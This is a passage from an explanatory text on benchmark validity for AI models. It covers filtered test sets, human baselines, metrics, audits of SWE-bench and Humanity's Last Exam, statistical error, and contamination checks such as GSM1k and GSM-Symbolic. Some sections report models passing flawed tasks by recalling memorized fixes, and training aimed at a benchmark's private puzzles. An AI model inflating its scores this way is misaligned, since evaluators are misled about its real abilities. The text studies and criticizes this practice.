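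It is less clear whether filtering also changes the ranking of models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Most models had scored 80–90% on one dataset, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model. The ranking depended heavily on which model was used for filtering. Human annotators had also disagreed disproportionately often on the questions that remained.

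Li found a milder effect on rankings when comparing systems on the questions that survived MMLU-Pro's filtering. Among 35 systems that scored clearly above guessing, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random subsets of the same size would produce. Rankings changed more among systems near the guessing level and among descendants of Meta's Llama 2 models, which made up half the filtering panel. Filtering may therefore do little to distort a ranking of strong models unrelated to the panel, but it does much more to distort claims about how hard a subject is for AI.

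GPQA's makers used people instead of AI models to filter questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the full set has 448 multiple-choice questions. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with web access, and experts scored 65%. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 initially scored 39% on it, compared with 25% for guessing. That score is easier to interpret than a first score on Humanity's Last Exam, because GPT-4's wrong answers weren't used to choose the questions.

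However, using people to filter questions biases the human scores. The expert checkers answered every Diamond question correctly because any question that either of them got wrong was removed. A fair expert baseline needs experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

### Trying the questions on people

Trying items on people shows whether the instructions make sense and whether anyone can solve the problem, which matters especially for puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI-3. It also provides the human baseline, which depends heavily on who the people are. A model that scored 50% on the full GPQA would score higher than skilled non-experts with web access but lower than experts, so one could truthfully call it either better or worse than humans. Humanity's Last Exam covers over a hundred subjects, so even "expert" is ambiguous. A chemist would probably do badly on the questions about Biblical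 Hebrew, so expert performance has to mean a different expert for each subject.

*SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of how scientific experiments will turn out, took its baseline from a separate group of experts from those who helped build the test, and gave them questions in their own fields. Question writers would know too much, and a biologist answering physics questions would make the baseline too low.

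The way people's results are combined also affects how hard a human baseline is to beat. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 researchers and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which makes it harder to beat than a typical expert. If two experts each have an independent 50% chance of beating the model, there is a 75% chance that at least one will.

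Similar people can produce very different baselines under different test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about images. Participants who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first baseline and 6 beat the second.

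Unlimited viewing time didn't produce a human maximum either, because people couldn't zoom in. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 61% under the best conditions. (The formats differed, so the comparison is rough.)

The most common failure at this step is to publish no human score, or to publish one without saying how it was measured. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports of image-question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline, 28 gave a score without the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any important differences between the human test and the model's.

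### Choosing the metric

Suppose each bakery order contains ten details, and a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It scores 95% if the metric is the share of correct details, but only about 60% if the metric is the share of perfect orders (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). The bakery should choose a metric based on the consequences of a mistake. If staff check every order, the share of correct details is informative, but if nobody checks the orders before baking, the share of perfect orders matters more.

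*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) shows that coding benchmarks differ in how they score partly correct work. In Vibe Code Bench, which has models build web applications, a sequence of user actions passes if at least 90% of its steps work. FrontierCode gives a solution a weighted score of zero if it fails any essential requirement.

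A metric can also measure an unrelated skill. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required answers in a structured format, so a correct answer could be marked wrong because of a misplaced bracket. Reporting one total score under a broad name is probably the most damaging choice. Berndt and colleagues point out that code that passes its tests is evidence of skill at writing code, but it doesn't establish that the model can work out what a client needs, review someone else's code or maintain an old system.

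### Recommendations and later practice

Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with any evidence that they were valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by allowing retries when a model gets the format wrong.
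3. Choose items that represent the whole task space, and include rewordings that are known to trip models up.
4. When reusing an old dataset, say so, explain the changes and compare scores on the two versions.
5. Check whether models have already seen the items, and keep a held-out set.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the wrong answers to see whether they come from a lack of the ability or from something else.
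8. Explain why the tasks and the metric support the claim, and how the benchmark differs from similar ones.

Bean and colleagues want benchmark makers to publish the list with a reason for each item they skip. They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy the whole list.

The review covers only academic conference papers up to 2024, so it misses many benchmarks that companies release themselves. Berndt and colleagues looked at nine coding benchmarks cited in the release reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, three leading models of autumn 2026. Eight had enough documentation to assess, and only two explicitly stated what ability they measure. Five reported only the share of tasks passed. The sample is tiny and only one researcher did the reading, but it shows little sign that definitions have improved in benchmarks that developers use to present their newest models.

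*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined papers from 2024 to 2026 in which a language model judged the systems under comparison. About 46% of the eligible papers reported uncertainty, so more than half gave readers no estimate of how far the result could be due to chance. The 46% is far above Bean and colleagues' 16.0%, but the difference doesn't show a trend, because Bean and colleagues looked at papers that introduce benchmarks rather than papers that compare systems.

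## Measurement error: faulty grading and chance

If the answer key for the bakery's test gives the wrong price for a wedding cake, a model that works out the right price loses the mark every time the bakery runs the test. This is *systematic error*, which consistently pushes a score in the same direction. *Random error* comes from luck, such as which 200 orders ended up in the test, or which of two plausible replies the model gave. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces random error but not systematic error, because the same share of the answer key would still be wrong.

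Testers can estimate random error with a formula, but someone has to read the questions to find systematic error. Few benchmarks have had as many careful readers as SWE-bench.

### How a bug report becomes a test item

Programmers who share code on GitHub report bugs there as *issues*. A developer who fixes one usually adds or edits a few tests to show that the fix works, then submits the fix and tests together as a *pull request*. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned such fixes from 12 Python projects into benchmark problems. For each problem, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix. Its solution is graded with the developer's tests, which it can't see. The developer's fix, known as the *gold patch*, is the reference solution.

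This method makes it easy to collect thousands of real bugs. But the developer wrote the tests to check one fix, so they may reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones. The issue may also leave out details the developers settled in conversation.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the bad items from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 items, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon began reporting scores on it with nearly every major release.

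### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The review found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

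In 49 of the 82 tasks, a fix could pass the tests only if it matched details of how the developer had written theirs. One of these tasks, from the Python code checker pylint, is to make a diagram-drawing feature take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value belongs where. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. That name does not appear in the issue, so a model that adds the feature but calls its function something else fails before the tests start.

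In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't mention. For example, a pull request for sympy, an algebra library, fixed three separate issues in one function, but the benchmark item describes only the third. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which is less than three points above the best score of 80.9%. A model could score higher than 83.6%, and the room for real improvement may be larger than three points, because models do pass flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a model passes 404 tasks and 31 of them are flawed, it has solved 373 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%, with 45 left. The audit covered only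 tasks that o3 found difficult, so the other 362 may contain flaws too.

A model can pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. For example, one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1, which was correct.

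OpenAI then checked more broadly for such memorization. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task, and had it spend 15 turns trying to elicit memorized details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Opus reproduced a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini gave details of the description and the fix when given only a task's ID number. For the strongest cases, a judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. This is good evidence that the models' training data included some of the tasks, but OpenAI gives examples rather than a count, so it doesn't establish how many points of any score came from memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

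### Errors in both directions

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 Verified tasks for over-strict tests, meaning tests that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. They had two language models from different companies assess each issue and its tests. For 117 tasks (23%), both models flagged the tests as over-strict. The top 30 published systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

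Those tasks could simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspicious requirements in their tests. They checked that the unrepaired code still failed and the gold patch still passed, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% now passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers loosened tests in the same way for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and many of those they inspected were incomplete. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the regraded patches that were correct. If all the newly passing patches were correct, the typical top-30 system would gain 45 tasks, or nine points, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

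Lenient tests inflate scores. Aggarwal and Hu describe SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for Verified. These rejected about 20% of the patches from the top 30 systems that had passed the original tests. For example, a system that passed 400 of the 500 tasks might lose 80 to stronger tests and gain 45 from fairer ones, lowering its score from 80% to 73%. Both corrections are uncertain, and the stronger tests may themselves be unfair. OpenAI's audit of Verified was unlikely to find the lenient tests because it covered only tasks that a model had trouble passing.

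### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, was supposed to be harder and cleaner. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and each task comes with written requirements as well as the issue. Others also moved to it, including the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its dashboard of model scores would use it.

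The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an independent programmer published an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done largely with Claude. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task requires that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so they never check this. Another task fails models that implement the operator "is not one of" correctly, because its tests were copied from a version of the software in which the operator mistakenly worked like "is one of".

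OpenAI's own audit came on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the code, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A second review, in which five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that "about 30%" of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

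Some of the tests were too strict or too lenient, and some prompts left out requirements or were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary in which the instructions call for one space but the hidden test expects two.

The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from sound tasks. The other 10.3 points must come from broken tasks, so the top-scoring model passed at least a third of them. That minimum share is 28% using the agents' count of 200 broken tasks and 42% using the engineers' count of 249.

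Passing broken tasks is less suspicious than it sounds, because "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. On their count, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of these, leaving at least 36 that the model passed despite some other fault. It may have guessed what the developers wanted, worked it out from the surrounding code, remembered the fix or copied it from the project's history.

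OpenAI had a reason to dislike Pro. According to The Decoder, its coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored just 31 on the test in runs by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But Scale AI went on to find even more to fix. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, released a version with 391 tasks repaired and 89 removed, which together make up 66% of the original. (That number isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, since for 223 of the repaired tasks the only specific change was to the grading files, such as running fewer irrelevant tests.)

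The most common fault in the instructions was a missing requirement, which affected 141 tasks. In one task, the model has to list the applications installed on a Mac. Models had reported "Sample.app", as the instructions implied they should, but the correct answer in the test was "Sample". None of the five systems solved the task until the team added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, and then all five did. To check each rewritten instruction, the team gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, and kept it only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

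The best system now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Newer models account for some of that score, but no system could have reached 99.4% on the old version without passing many broken tasks. The repairs made the scores more trustworthy and also showed that the test was nearly saturated.

Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks. An audit in *SWEPatchTest* (2026) gave a passing grade to the tests for 110 of them, compared with 461 of Pro's 731. But *TestJack* (2026) classes 29 of DeepSWE's prompts as underspecified. Both findings can be right, because *TestJack* counts a prompt as underspecified if it leaves out a requirement that most successful models ignore. The official tests may not check that requirement either, in which case the omission doesn't lower any model's score.

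### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Exams are simpler to grade than coding tests, but their answer keys can contain errors. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published papers and found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers did their own check and found 18%.

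Zhai and colleagues reviewed the whole exam. They certified 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. The revised questions did not necessarily have wrong answers, because a mistake in the worked solution, which graders never look at, was enough to put a question in that group.

GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original exam and 43.3% on the revised one. On the items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. A gain of 38 points on those items raised the overall score by 10 points, so they must make up about a quarter of the exam. Most other models' scores give nearly the same fraction.

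One of the revised questions concerns a method for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects it. What share should the large model accept if the two are identical? The original key said less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is what the theory predicts. (An engineer could defend the first answer, so even a repair can involve a judgement call.)

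The repairs may also favour AI models, since the team used models' answers to help find and check the errors. Human experts made the final decisions, but they may have been quicker to notice a wrong answer key when several models agreed on a different answer. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max's score rose about as much as its rivals' scores, so there's no sign that the repairs favoured Qwen.

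The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report the exam's scores with error bars, such as 25.3% plus or minus 1.7 points for GPT-5. The 1.7 points cover only chance. They don't account for mistakes in the answer key, which moved GPT-5.2's score by about six times that margin.

### The standard error

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the *standard error* of its score, the typical effect of chance, is

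√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Testers usually report a range that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Here that is 3.5 points, so the range is 76.5% to 83.5%. If they repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would include the model's true success rate.

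Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Measuring an 80% score to within one point either way would take over 6,000 questions, while GPQA Diamond has 198 and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500.

The standard error formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench would have a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model could never fail a further question. Dan and colleagues use a better method, the Wilson interval, for SWE-bench Pro V2. Claude Opus 5 failed four of the 642 tasks, which gives a range of 98.4% to 99.8%. Claude Fable 5.1's range of 98.0% to 99.6% overlaps with this, so the scores don't establish that Opus 5 is the better programmer.

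### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, there can be good evidence that one is better even if their score ranges overlap. Some questions are hard for every model, and if the test happens to contain many of them, both scores fall together, so the difference between the scores is more reliable than either score.

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 questions and model B solves 385. They both solve 380, A alone solves 20, B alone solves 5, and neither solves the other 95. A is three points ahead. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points and the range would be three points plus or minus 5.1, which could easily be nothing. In a *paired comparison*, only the 25 questions on which they differ count. The standard error is then

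√(20 + 5 − (20 − 5)²/500)/500,

or about 1.0 point. The range becomes three points plus or minus 1.9, so A is probably better.

Pairing results by task can also show that a gap could easily be due to chance. Dan and colleagues ran the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the same 642 tasks with different harnesses. It solved 95.6% with mini-swe-agent and 96.6% with Pi. It solved 15 tasks only with mini-swe-agent and 21 only with Pi, and a split like that is common when there is no real difference.

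Someone who makes enough comparisons will find a gap that looks real by chance. Dan and colleagues compared six pairs of harnesses for GLM-5.3 and another model, Kimi K3. One pair differed significantly by the usual standard, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. If none of the six differences were real and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A leaderboard with dozens of models has the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for such calculations, reanalyses one public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models aren't statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

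### Questions that aren't independent

The formula for the standard error assumes that each question provides separate information, which often isn't true. A reading test might have 100 passages with five questions on each, and a model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong. In the extreme case, where a model always gets all five right or all five wrong, the test effectively has 100 questions instead of 500, and the range around a score of 80% grows from 3.5 points either way to 7.8. SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, so a model that is unusually good at Django has an advantage on many of them.

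To allow for this, testers can calculate a *clustered* standard error, which treats related questions as a group. This can greatly increase the margin of error. Aggarwal and Hu's figure of 61% comes from 2,186 patches, and the simple formula would give a range of two points either way. But the patches belong to just 108 tasks, and loosening one requirement tends to make all the patches for that task pass together. Aggarwal and Hu therefore resampled whole tasks and got a range of 52% to 69%, about four times as wide.

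Published error bars often miss such effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of ±3.5 points should be between ±5.8 and ±8.8 points.

### Running the test again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. *evalci* notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

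Repeating the test reduces only the luck that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Suppose a model always solves 350 of 500 questions, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 80%, and two runs will typically differ by one or two points. Averaging five runs reduces the margin of error from 3.5 points either way to 3.0, and even infinitely many runs would only reduce it to 2.9. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. Testers who treat five runs of 500 questions as 2,500 separate results would report a margin of 1.6 points, which is much too narrow.

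Dan and colleagues studied what determines whether an attempt at a task succeeds, using three models and three harnesses. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. They describe most of the remaining 65% as variation between runs. But they counted only one attempt for each combination of task, model and harness, so that share must also include cases in which a task suited one model better than another.

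### Prompt wording and answer format

Testers choose one way to phrase the instructions, and another reasonable choice might have given a different score. With a single fixed prompt, the error from this choice acts as a systematic error, because the same wording helps or hurts the model on every run. If testers average results over many wordings, the error becomes random, and they can measure it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with paraphrases and treats all versions of a question as one cluster.

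The effect of prompt wording varies a lot between models. Aggarwal and Hu replaced their judges' long, detailed instructions with a single paragraph. The GPT judge's detection rate for known over-strict tests fell from 88% to 77%, while the Claude judge's fell only from 83% to 81%. The researchers also ran the original prompt a second time, and the joint verdict changed on 6 of 138 tasks, compared with 9 for the short prompt. The changes seen with the short prompt were therefore partly due to chance.

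The choice of harness also affects some models more than others. The open-weight model Inkling solved 84.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 with the harness Pi and 91.6% with OpenCode. GLM-5.3's scores with its best and worst harnesses differed by less than a percentage point. A ranking of models can therefore depend on the harness even if the harness hardly matters for most of them.

Two exams on the same subject can also give different scores just because one is multiple choice, which lets a model guess. About 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice with at least five options. Blind guessing on ordinary questions of this kind would earn up to 4.8% of the marks on the whole exam. GPT-4o scored only 2.7%, but the questions were chosen partly based on its failures. Models did better on the multiple-choice questions than on those that required an exact answer.

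### When a model does the marking

A program that looks for an exact match will reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". Humanity's Last Exam therefore uses a language model, o3-mini, to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the key. Other benchmarks have models judge whole essays or pieces of code, which may have no key.

Grading errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a grader fails 5% of correct answers and passes 5% of wrong ones. A model that gets 80% of the questions right will score 77%, because the grader fails more of its correct answers than it passes of its wrong ones. A model that gets 20% right will score 23%, for the opposite reason. The errors reduce the gap between the two models from 60 points to 54.

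Testers can correct for this if they know how often the grader agrees with people. On tasks whose status was already known, mostly from human reviews, Aggarwal and Hu's pair of judges caught 89% of the over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. But these were clear cases, and the two judges agreed with each other less on Verified as a whole, scoring 0.61 rather than 0.82 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with people also depends on the question. SPICE, another tool Aggarwal and Hu describe, matched the majority of human annotators 87.3% of the time on whether an issue was clear, but only 68.5% on whether the tests were adequate.

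People sometimes overrule AI reviewers as well. When Dan and colleagues used AI agents to look for faults in SWE-bench Pro, their engineers rejected the agents' complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks flagged. In OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, the engineers and agents identified overlapping faults in 74% of cases. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a model that matches one expert that often may be as good a judge as another expert.

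Aggarwal and Hu's estimates can also be adjusted for the judges' known error rates. For Verified, the adjustment hardly changes the 23%. On Pro, the judges flagged 35% of the tasks as having over-strict tests but caught only 78% of the known cases. If they wrongly flag 4% of Pro's fair tasks, as they do on Verified, the true share is about 42%. Nobody has measured that false-alarm rate on Pro, because it has no set of tasks that people have confirmed to be fair.

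## Contamination: when a model has met the test before

Even a benchmark with thousands of questions and a perfect answer key can mislead if the model saw those questions in training. *Contamination* means that a model's training data included a benchmark's questions, their answers or close copies of them. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public, so contamination can easily happen by accident.

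### Degrees of contamination

A model's training data could prepare it for GSM8K's cookie problem in several ways. The most direct is to include the problem with its answer, 6. The data could also include a French translation, or a version in which Beth bakes muffins. A forum post about why people get the problem wrong could reveal the method without repeating the question. The data could also contain thousands of invented problems about sharing baked goods, none of which is in the benchmark.

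*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact duplicates from *semantic duplicates*, which look different but share the same logical core, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and one model's training data contained a different program that does the same job.

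### The border with ordinary learning

Students can fairly prepare for an exam by working through past papers, but if only the numbers change each year, they may get full marks and still not know how to answer a question in a new form. This matters if an employer takes the mark as a sign of general mathematical ability, but not if the exam is a sample of the work the job involves.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could train a model for a puzzle test without seeing the private puzzles. The model invents puzzles like the public examples and solves them, a program checks the solutions, the model trains on the successful reasoning, and the cycle repeats. If the private puzzles are of the same kind, keeping them secret gives little protection. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, partly because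 Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being told it. A model trained this way can solve new puzzles of that kind, but its score is no longer good evidence that it can handle problems nobody prepared it for.

One way to tell drilling from broader learning is to check whether the gain carries over to other tests of the same ability. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the half it hadn't seen. Its score on a different set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this *shallow generalization*, because the model improved at the benchmark but not at a related one. This is weak evidence that the gain didn't carry over, though, because guessing on the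 detective puzzles would score about 24%, and they may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement.

The results were different for coding. Training on semantic duplicates of half of MBPP raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points and on a separate coding test, HumanEval, by 12. Because the gains carried over to questions that weren't duplicated in training, this looks more like practice than cheating. Training on exact duplicates raised accuracy on the copied questions by 17 points but barely changed it on the other half, and the HumanEval score fell.

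A model that searches the web during a test can find the answers there, even if its training data was clean. If the test is meant to show that the model can answer chemistry questions with a browser, it should be allowed to read papers, but not a page with the benchmark's answers, because no such page will exist for a chemist's next question. Testers can block known answer pages and read the search logs, but it may be hard to tell how much of an answer the model found and how much it worked out. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao on the same difficulty in research. At one extreme, a model repeats a published solution. Closer to the other, it combines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do.

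### Ways to detect contamination

Developers commonly search their training data for long runs of text that also appear in a benchmark. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row, and for GPT-4, 50 matching characters. Such searches miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't run them because the training data is secret. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried several filters on the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data, the best one caught 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. All of them together caught 10.9%, and for MBPP only 0.6%. (Olmo's developers had already filtered for overlapping text, so many of the easy cases were probably gone.)

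Some benchmark makers add a *canary string*, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every file that contains test items. Developers can discard any document containing the code from their training data, and outsiders can ask a finished model to recite it. A model that succeeds has probably trained on at least one such document. But someone who copies a question into a forum post is unlikely to copy the code, and the filtering only happens if developers choose to do it.

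Testers can also show a model part of an item and ask for the rest, which is how OpenAI found that leading models had memorized some SWE-bench fixes. If a model reproduces a long and unusual passage exactly, that is hard to explain unless it saw the passage in training. Failing to reproduce the passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the item, because it may have learned the answer without being able to recite the question.

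*Likelihood tests* use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each next piece of text. If a model gives a benchmark's exact wording an unusually high probability, it may have seen that wording before. However, ordinary text can also get a high probability because it is easy to predict, and many companies don't let outsiders see the probabilities.

Another sign of contamination is a drop in scores on questions published after the model's training data ends. Testers need only the dates to check for this, but newer questions may also be harder, so Astra's lower score on ExploitBench's recent flaws was ambiguous. A new question can also rest on an old idea, which testers can't tell from the dates.

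The last method is to write a whole new test of the same kind, or alter the old questions, and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers did both with GSM8K.

### A fresh copy: GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps, without help from a language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and problems were thrown out if the two answers differed. The team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models tend to do worse with larger numbers.

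The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, so the team checked this in three ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets, although models that weak might not reveal a small difference in difficulty.

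The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on them, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops did more than recite answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

Models that gave GSM8K's wording a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models gave it a high probability and hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the wording a fairly low probability, so a likelihood test would not have flagged it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on machine-made data taught Math-Shepherd GSM8K's chains of reasoning, even if it never saw the problems.

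### Altered copies: GSM-Symbolic

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 altered versions of the 100-question test.

Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range of scores on the altered versions. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also proposed the much broader hypothesis that language models can't reason logically and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data.

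GSM-Symbolic also emphasizes how much scores varied between versions of the test. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. But a model with an 80% chance of solving each question would typically show a gap of about 18 points across 50 versions, just by luck. The expected gap is smaller if the model finds some templates much easier than others. A 12-point gap is therefore weak evidence of fragile reasoning.

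The lower scores on altered questions are better evidence, but the altered questions may also be harder. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that they contain larger numbers than the originals, although the GSM-Symbolic paper had said the range of numbers did not increase significantly. A model that can plan a solution but makes mistakes when multiplying large numbers will do worse on the altered questions even if it never saw GSM8K.

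Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models and treated all versions of the same template as related. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change, and for half of those the change was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the size of the numbers. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers could explain the drop only by learned patterns.

That doesn't rule out a drop in the other models, because a test with only 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. The original count of 21 out of 25 also looks too lopsided to be luck, since a count at least that high would happen about once in 2,200 tries if each model were equally likely to fall on either side. But every model took the same 100 original questions, so if those were slightly easier than their altered versions, nearly all the models would score lower on the altered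 ones. GSM-Symbolic is therefore decent evidence that GSM8K scores slightly overstated how well models solve similar problems, but it doesn't establish that memorization was the reason.

The paper's best-known result came from adding an irrelevant detail to problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. On questions of this kind, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and a smaller model's fell by over 65 points.

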